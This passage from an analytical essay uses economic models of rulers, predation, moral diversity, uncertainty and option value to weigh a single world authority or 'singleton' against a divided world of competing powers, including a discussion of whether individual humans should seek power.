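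A ruler who expects to fall soon has less reason for restraint. Olson points out that such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during the rest of his rule. Ignoring interest, he gains by seizing a farm worth 100 that yields 5 a year in tax if he expects to last less than 20 years. But a long reign may not be enough to make him govern well. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that trade enriches merchants who may then demand power, that education makes subjects more aware of their low status, and that roads help rebels reach the capital.

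The threshold is much higher in the model in *Make us a king* (Grossman, 2002). Each person chooses to be a producer or a predator, and producers divide their resources between production and guarding what they produce. Let z measure how effective predators are. In anarchy, people become predators until predators and producers are equally well off. There are then z predators for every producer, and producers put z units of resources into guarding for every unit they put into production. Everyone ends up with 1/(1 + z)² of what they could have had without predators.

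A state can improve on this by making all producers guard slightly more at once. Predation then yields less than production, so nobody chooses it, and output rises to 1/(1 + z) of its potential. If the state acts on the producers' behalf, they are always better off than in anarchy.

A king who acts for himself also deters all predators, because he can't tax them. But his taxes make honest work less attractive, so he has to devote more resources to guarding. At z = 1, guarding takes 71% of all resources under the king, compared with 50% under a state that acts for producers. The table gives consumption as a share of potential output.

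| Effectiveness of predators (z) | Everyone in anarchy | Producers under their own state | Producers under a king | The king's elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64% | 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 25% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 17% | 4.2% | 4.6% |

Subjects are better off under the king only if z is above about 3.02, where anarchy wastes 94% of potential output. Total output, including what the elite consumes, is higher under the king once anarchy wastes 62%. An evaluator who considers the elite's spending half as valuable as the producers' would prefer the king once anarchy wastes about 84%. So even here, the break-even point depends heavily on how much the evaluator's values overlap with the ruler's.

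Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, are more pessimistic still. In their model, subjects gain from a single ruler only if he is worse than bandits at taking what the subjects produce, and Konrad and Skaperdas can't think of a reason why he would be. In one example, each person gets 25% of potential output in anarchy but only about 15% under a ruler who provides perfect security. Total output also falls if the ruler's elite corps makes up more than a sixth of the population. By contrast, McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, assumes that the ruler keeps power at no cost.

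The disagreement comes mainly from whether a ruler can commit to a tax rate. Olson's subjects know they can keep whatever is left after tax, so they work. Konrad and Skaperdas's ruler takes whatever his guards can seize, so his subjects put effort into hiding and defending their output instead. An authority that could make binding promises would therefore be worth much more than one with the same army that couldn't.

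These results may make a ruler with advanced AI look better than he would be. Olson's ruler leaves his subjects an incentive to work only because he needs their output. If machines produced everything, he could take it all without losing revenue.

However, the historical record may in one respect understate the case for a world authority. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that strong rulers reduced violence among their subjects but then fought neighbouring rulers and rival heirs, which moved much of the conflict to a higher level. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, when anyone can set up as a lord, competing lords spend almost everything that protection saves on fighting one another. A world authority would have no neighbours to fight, though it could still suffer struggles over succession.

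### How many people should share control

Forethought estimates that if an authority keeps the peace, the best number of powerholders (the people whose values direct the resources) is between about 10,000 and one million. This assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

The estimate combines the models of moral diversity described earlier. Adding powerholders stops improving reflection at about 10,000. The risk from destroyers is also a reason to stop there, but Forethought gives it less weight. The chance of including someone with the right values keeps rising until there are between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

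Shared goals give another reason to have as many as a million powerholders. Forethought guesses that m, the weight each person puts on a shared good compared with a private one, lies between one in a million and one, with equal probability for each factor of ten. A deal needs at least 1/m people, so the chance that N people are enough is log₁₀(N)/6, which is 33% for 100 people, 67% for 10,000 and 100% for a million. Going from one powerholder to 100 therefore raises the chance as much as going from 10,000 to a million. For this reason, Forethought considers it especially important to prevent coups by small groups, compared with more diffuse concentrations of power such as rising wealth inequality.

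Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is above this range. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of people who seize it, and they assume that the correct values are linear. Correcting for these would probably raise the ideal number. The figures also depend heavily on guesses about how rare the right values are, and the number of powerholders overstates the number of value systems if the powerholders think alike.

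Ten thousand people can share control without each having an army. In the contest model with fairly indecisive weapons (m = 0.25), 10,000 separate powers with no values in common would use over 99.9% of their resources on arms, while two stable blocs would use 20%. A world can therefore accommodate many value systems much more easily than many armed groups, which is the main attraction of an enforced settlement.

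An authority that can collect taxes may also raise M itself. In Forethought's view, shared moral goods are most likely to get funding if power is widely spread and a government can tax people to pay for the goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent polities with no way to compel contributions. It also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, within certain classes of one-shot voluntary schemes, none can guarantee that everyone contributes.

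In the earlier example of 1,000 people who valued a shared good 1% as much as a private one, a voluntary contract gave each person about 3.7 on average, while compulsory contributions would give each 10. They would therefore gain from an authority that consumed up to 63% of their resources, even if there were no conflict for it to prevent.

Forethought would accept a small number of governments instead of one. Konrad and Skaperdas's work on competing lords is a reason for caution, because governments that fight over taxpayers could waste the money they collect.

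### Who controls the enforcer?

An authority strong enough to stop every war could also take everything from the people it governs. In *Do Pessimistic Assumptions About Human Behavior Justify Government?*, Powell and Coyne argue that if we expect people to plunder one another without an enforcer, we should expect the people who run the enforcer to plunder too. The economist James Buchanan compared the state to a baseball umpire. Powell and Coyne reply that this umpire is also a player, and that no third party can hold the state to the contract. Citizens could rebel, but each rebel would bear the full risk of rebelling and receive only a small part of the benefit.

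In the numerical example, the settlement was worth 0.54 and the unenforced division 0.42. If capture of the authority would lead to a future worth 0.05, the settlement is still better as long as the chance of capture is below 25%. This limit rises to 50% if the future after capture would be worth 0.3, and falls to 8% if it would be worth −1.

These are chances over the authority's whole existence, so even a small annual risk could be too high. With a 0.1% chance of capture each year, the cumulative chance would exceed 25% within 300 years. If nobody could later remove the captor, and most of the future's value came after that point, the settlement would be a poor choice.

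Powell and Coyne describe Buchanan's ideal enforcer as an automated machine completely outside the game. An AI might come closer to this than any human official, but its developers would still be players. Somebody would have to verify that they had not built it to favor their own side.

Modern states provide some evidence that people can restrain an enforcer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit courts, legislatures, elections and the separation of powers, which together mean that anyone who tries to use force illegitimately faces resistance from many directions. Organised warfare has virtually disappeared inside states where these institutions are well established. Powell and Coyne object that the branches of a government can gain by cooperating against the citizens. This is a serious objection, but it depends on their assumption that officials and citizens have no morality or ideology, which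 is a poor description of most officials and rebels.

The powers could also keep some weapons in case they needed to resist the authority. Suppose this raised the remaining conflict loss from 5% to 15% but cut the chance of capture from 25% to 5%. With a captured future worth 0.05, the settlement's expected value would rise from 0.42 to 0.46. But weakening the authority doesn't always help. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, models a self-interested ruler who can invest in public goods. Taxes stifle the economy if the state is too strong, but a state that is too weak also causes losses.

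### Why rivals might refuse

The powers that would have to join a settlement may not want it, even if an outside evaluator ranks it first. A would-be controller with linear values scores their own rule at 1, so they would turn down any settlement if they were sure of winning.

A power that is likely, but not certain, to win might accept a settlement, but only for a larger share. Suppose two powers have 80% and 20% of the resources, and the smaller has a 6% chance of winning a war, as in the earlier example. If the war would destroy a fifth of everything and neither side values what the other would do, the war is worth about 0.75 to the larger power and 0.05 to the smaller. If the authority and the remaining conflict would waste 9.75%, the larger power needs at least 83% of the resources to prefer the settlement, while the smaller would accept as little as 5%.

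A deal is therefore possible here, but it would have to change the present shares. In general, a deal is possible whenever the settlement would waste less than the war. An evaluator whose allies are on the weaker side should estimate M from the share those allies could get by bargaining, which might be much less than their current share.

The powers also need to trust the deal while they disarm. Ordinary treaties depend on each side's ability to fight, but this one would remove that ability, so Garfinkel and Skaperdas ask how anyone could enforce a contract about the means of enforcement. They have no complete answer, but they note that power-sharing arrangements in medieval Genoa, seventeenth-century England and South Africa followed long periods of conflict or the threat of more. If the powers had to lose 10% of the future's value to conflict before they agreed, the settlement in the main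 example would still be worth 0.49, compared with 0.42 for a world that never agreed.

An enforced settlement would be easier to establish among a small number of parties. Olson argues that small groups can often establish peace voluntarily because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In large groups, the free-rider problem is much worse, and he knows of no large society that achieved a peaceful order through an agreement among its individual members. Ten armed powers might therefore create an authority that ten thousand could not, although one mistaken refusal could still block a plan that needed unanimous consent.

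### What a majority can forbid

Even without a coup, a democratic authority could destroy much of the value of a settlement by banning what an unpopular minority wants to do. The ban would apply everywhere, whereas in a divided world the minority might still do as it liked in its own territory. In Forethought's model with 10,000 powerholders, the future was worth 0.43 because a handful of altruists could buy the distant galaxies from people who hardly wanted them. If the majority preferred to leave those galaxies empty and banned anyone from colonising them, the future would be worth almost nothing by the altruists' standard.

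McGuire and Olson expect a majority to limit its taxes because high taxes reduce its own members' income, but this reasoning doesn't extend to bans, since a majority loses nothing by banning something that only other people want. With the same costs and conflict losses as in the main example, an evaluator whose values depend entirely on the threatened activity should prefer the unenforced division if the authority has more than a 22% chance of banning that activity.

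Taxation can hurt minorities in a milder way. Forethought notes that a minority's preferred public goods may go unfunded while its taxes pay for goods it doesn't care about. It would prefer to let any group fund the goods its members collectively value without charging anyone else, but it has found no reliable way to do so.

A constitution could restrict the authority to keeping the peace and collecting a limited tax. But a rule that let each power use its own resources however it liked would also permit cruelty to digital minds, so most evaluators would want some exceptions, and a majority could try to widen them. The minority could instead pay the majority not to ban what the minority wants to do. The price might be low if most people barely cared, but the majority would then have a reason to threaten bans just to collect payments.

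## How should the comparison be made when the inputs are uncertain?

The examples so far mostly give each input a single number, but nobody knows the conflict loss or the chance of a good controller that precisely. An evaluator can list the scenarios they consider possible, give each a probability, and calculate S and (1 − c)M in each. The option with the higher probability-weighted average is better, though it may do worse in most scenarios or when every input takes its most likely value.

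### Averages and typical cases

Suppose there is a 90% chance that people's values never converge, in which case a divided world at peace is worth 0.02 and a singleton 0.01. There is a 10% chance that most people, including most possible rulers, would come to recognise and pursue what is best. In that case the divided world is worth 0.50, and the singleton is worth 0.70 because it doesn't have to compromise. On average, the divided world is worth 0.068 and the singleton 0.079, so the singleton is the better choice even though there is a 90% chance that it turns out worse.

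The less likely scenario determines the result because the options differ by 0.20 in it, compared with 0.01 in the other. A scenario in which both options were worth 0.9 would not affect the choice, despite its high value, because the options would not differ.

Averaging the break-even conflict loss, c*, across scenarios gives the wrong answer. In this example, c* is 50% in the first scenario and −40% in the second. The weighted average is 41%, which would suggest that the divided world could lose a lot to conflict and still match the singleton. But c* calculated from the average values is −16%, so the singleton does better even without conflict.

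Averaging each input separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose M is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If powers fight hardest when there is most to win, c might be 80% in the first case and zero in the second. The divided world is then worth 0.18 or 0.10, an average of 0.14. Multiplying the average M of 0.5 by the average surviving fraction of 60% gives 0.30, more than twice the correct figure.

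In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives an argument for a single decision-maker that depends on averages. He returns to the toy model of five factors, whose product averages 1/32 if the factors are independent and 1/6 if they move together. Putting one person in charge of all five could make them move together. That person could do 28% worse on every factor and still match five independent decision-makers on average.

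Most such rulers would still be disappointing, with a median result of only 0.03, and the best tenth of them account for nearly half of the average. In a footnote to *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill calls the argument intriguing but warns that centralised power has a terrible record. The comparison also assumes that a ruler who gets one issue right gets them all right, while a divided world's decisions are unrelated to one another. Shared institutions or open debate could make those decisions correlated too.

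### When there may be no average

Some evaluators may have no expected value to compare. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined if three claims that many philosophers accept together are all true: a life counts equally whenever it occurs, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in each life, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

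The Pasadena game, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how this can happen. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third, and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, as Wilkinson explains, gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum of the terms approaches about 0.69. If we instead take two losses after every gain, the sum approaches about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The game has no expected value because nothing about it makes one order correct.

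We are unlikely to face this game, so Wilkinson describes a more realistic case. Civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and each cluster founds new ones at least as fast as clusters die out. The average year in a cluster might be good or bad. Extremely large totals are then unlikely, but their probabilities don't fall fast enough to keep the expected value finite. The good outcomes contribute positive infinity and the bad ones negative infinity, so the overall expected value is undefined, even though the total is certain to be finite.

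If this model had even a small probability of being right, no option would have an expected value. Expected value theory then couldn't rank a singleton against a divided world, or saving a child's life against doing nothing.

The break-even models avoid the problem by assuming a fixed stock of resources with a best possible use, which limits how good the future can be. If there is also a limit on how bad it can be, the average always exists. But Wilkinson points out that we don't know that endless growth is impossible, so an evaluator with linear values can't take such limits for granted.

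One response is to give extreme outcomes less weight, as a risk-sensitive person would. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory. Under his Invariant Value Theory, the evaluator ignores equally small probabilities at the best and worst ends of the range, averages the rest, and takes the value that this average approaches as the ignored probabilities shrink to zero. A future with equal chances of equally large good and bad totals then scores 0. A drawback of the theory is that one option can be better than another but stop being better when each is mixed with the same third option.

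The theory also implies that if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance that it exists, however small, outweighs any finite benefit today. Even the slightest effect on that chance would then outweigh a war that destroyed a fixed amount of value. Wilkinson acknowledges that our real options may be too complicated for even this theory to compare. An evaluator who keeps the scale from 0 to 1 without being sure that there is a physical limit is in effect choosing the other solution, and has to accept diminishing returns at the extremes.

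### The value of waiting

The evaluator may be able to learn more before choosing. Suppose M = 0.6, S = 0.25, and c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Centralising now is worth 0.25. Never centralising is worth 0.54 if c is low and 0.06 if it is high, or 0.30 on average. But an evaluator who learns c first can keep the division if c is low and centralise if it is high, which is worth

0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.395,

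or about 0.40.

Economists call the gain of 0.095 over the best immediate commitment a quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that people can't restore once they clear it. If they preserve it for now, they can still clear it later. A singleton resembles the cleared forest if its rule would be very hard to undo.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the value of being able to act later. Suppose S is 0.40 in the same example. An evaluator who had to choose immediately would centralise, since 0.40 is more than the 0.30 from staying divided. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.47, so even this evaluator should wait. Compared with never centralising, the ability to centralise later adds 0.10, and learning c adds another 0.07.

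Information has value only if it could change the decision. With S back at 0.25, a forecast of c that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth about 0.35. A forecast that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because even after a warning of heavy conflict the divided world would be worth 0.252, slightly more than the singleton.

All of this assumes that control can still be centralised later. If it can't, waiting is worth 0.30, the same as never centralising. The evaluator with S = 0.25 still loses nothing by waiting, because they wouldn't centralise now anyway. But with S = 0.40, waiting is better than centralising now only if the chance of being able to centralise later is above 59%.

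That chance may be hard to judge. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studies a parallel question, whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. Better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could each take that ability away, and governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose it. He therefore recommends acting early to keep the option, which he thinks would mean giving up relatively little.

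Waiting is also less attractive if conflict does lasting damage in the meantime. If the delay destroys some fraction of the future that follows, waiting is still better than centralising now when that fraction is below 37% for S = 0.25, or below 15% for S = 0.40. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a similar problem, in which people learn about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can reverse it, and waiting has a downside because people are impatient. The powers in a divided world face an especially awkward version of this problem, because the most convincing evidence that c is high might be a catastrophic war.

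The ability to centralise is itself dangerous, because somebody has to hold it. Suppose that, in the example with S = 0.25, a ruthless group might use it immediately and produce a future worth 0.05. If the chance of this is above 28%, the evaluator would do better to give up the option permanently.

Temporary institutions could let people learn about centralisation without committing to it. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and after five years its members started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Members of a temporary world authority could see how well it kept the peace before deciding whether to renew it, but only if they remained strong enough to refuse.

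The value of waiting may still matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but had much less effect than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In the main example, the whole gain from learning c is 0.095, and an evaluator could easily misjudge S by more than that.

### Should the evaluator seek power?

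Someone might argue that the evaluator should try to gain as much power as possible if only a narrow range of futures is nearly ideal and few other people will ever come to share the evaluator's values. Forethought replies by comparing three scenarios. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly ever converge on the same values. In the second, humans converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. In the third, a fairly high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens converge.

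Forethought considers the second scenario the least plausible. It thinks shared human preferences are too weak to lead different people to such a narrow target. Something about the world itself, such as better arguments for the right view, would have to draw people towards it, and that would probably influence other minds too.

Power-seeking makes most sense in the first scenario. In the earlier example, a person has a billionth of all power, and the future starts at a hundred-millionth of its potential value by their standard. That is ten times their share of power because, as Forethought explains in a footnote, they might influence major decisions and trade with others. By multiplying their power a hundredfold, they could raise the future's value to a millionth of its potential.

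In the third scenario, where a surviving future is worth 10% of its potential, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds the same amount. Forethought thinks a devoted person could do better than that, so that person should act mainly as if values will converge.

The two strategies tie at exactly these figures, so the conclusion depends on how much more than one in 100,000 a person could achieve and on how likely the scenarios are. If the first scenario is ten times as likely as the third, the person would have to raise the chance of survival by about one in 10,000 for the strategies to tie.

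Forethought acknowledges that the reply doesn't work for someone who is already extremely powerful, and such people are the ones who might actually become a singleton. Suppose a person has a thousandth of all power and, by the same tenfold rule, expects the future to achieve a hundredth of its potential by their standard. Doubling their power would add another hundredth. To match that in the third scenario, they would have to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points.

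Forethought calls its other reason for focusing on the third scenario much more debatable, and this reason is more personal. MacAskill expects to care more about what happens on a cosmic scale if values converge, and to have preferences closer to common sense if they don't. Someone who expects to care equally either way could reject this reason.

MacAskill has other arguments against seeking power. People usually achieve more when they pursue goals that others share, and someone who didn't know which position they would occupy would prefer a larger total to a larger share for one person. He also warns that people may be wrong about their own motives, because evolution could have favoured those who sincerely believe they would use power well but then use it selfishly. He doesn't consider these arguments decisive, since abolitionists and suffragists had to build influence for decades, and well-meaning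 people can be too trusting of bad actors.

An evaluator might want a singleton without wanting to run it, so none of this settles whether one would be good. In the third scenario, a ruler is also more likely to end up with the right values. MacAskill still favours keeping many moral perspectives in power there, so that people can argue and adopt the better ideas. This advice is sound only if competition between ideas keeps improving values, which some of his readers doubt.

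### One example in four steps

A single example shows how the verdict can change as we use the formulas derived earlier to add trade, harm and an enforced settlement to the overlap model.

| Step | Divided world | Singleton | Better option | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear values, no trade | 0.13 | 0.19 | Singleton | Chance of a good controller below 3.7% |
| 2. Trade triples M | 0.40 | 0.19 | Divided world | Conflict loss above 67% |
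| 3. Threats and a possible cruel ruler | −0.01 | 0.13 | Singleton | Executed threats below 1.3% of resources |
| 4. Enforced settlement | 0.51 | 0.13 | Settlement | Chance of capture by a cruel ruler above 25% |

In step 1, the power share w, the chance of a good controller p and the value overlap θ are all 0.1, so a peaceful divided world and a singleton are both worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A conflict loss of 30% reduces the divided world's value to 0.13. If people with other values were three times as likely to win control, p would be 3.6% and the two options would be worth almost the same. With p still at 0.1, the divided world would lead if the evaluator's allies held more than 19% of its resources.

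In step 2, trade triples M to 0.57, and the same conflict loss leaves 0.40. Two powers with linear values could at most double what they get, so tripling requires either many powers with shared goals or some powers that will give up resources they hardly want for little in return. Trade needs to raise M by only 43% for the divided world to lead. A singleton could catch up if the chance of a good controller rose from 10% to 33%.

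In step 3, executed threats use 2% of all resources, and the harm weight k is 20. The divided world is now worth

(1 − 0.3 − 0.02) × 0.57 − 20 × 0.02 = −0.01.

The singleton has a 5% chance of producing a future worth −1, which lowers its expected value to

0.95 × 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.13.

An evaluator who isn't sure that powers would carry out threats should average over both possibilities. If the alternative is that no threats are carried out, the singleton leads only when the chance of threats on this scale is above 65%.

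The harm weight, k, matters just as much, and the divided world would lead if k were below about 13. A k of 20 could be an average, as when an evaluator is 90% confident that k is 1 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 191. The divided world is then probably better, but the singleton has the higher expected value. This assumes that good counts the same whether k is 1 or 191, and a different way of comparing the two scales could change the result.

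The singleton's lead in step 3 also depends on how much harm a cruel ruler would do. With k at 20, a future is worth −1 if the ruler uses only about 6% of resources harmfully. If the ruler used all resources harmfully, the future would be worth −20, and a chance of just over 1% of such a ruler would put the divided world ahead.

In step 4, a common authority uses 5% of resources, prevents threats and reduces the conflict loss to 5%. The settlement is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.57 = 0.51. If the authority prevented only half of the threats, the settlement would still be worth 0.31. Even if it blocked all gains from trade, the settlement would be worth 0.17, slightly more than the singleton is worth.

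The 25% limit on the chance of capture assumes that the captor's rule would be worth −1. If it were worth −20, the limit would fall to just under 2%, and the evaluator would have to be almost certain that nobody could ever seize the authority.
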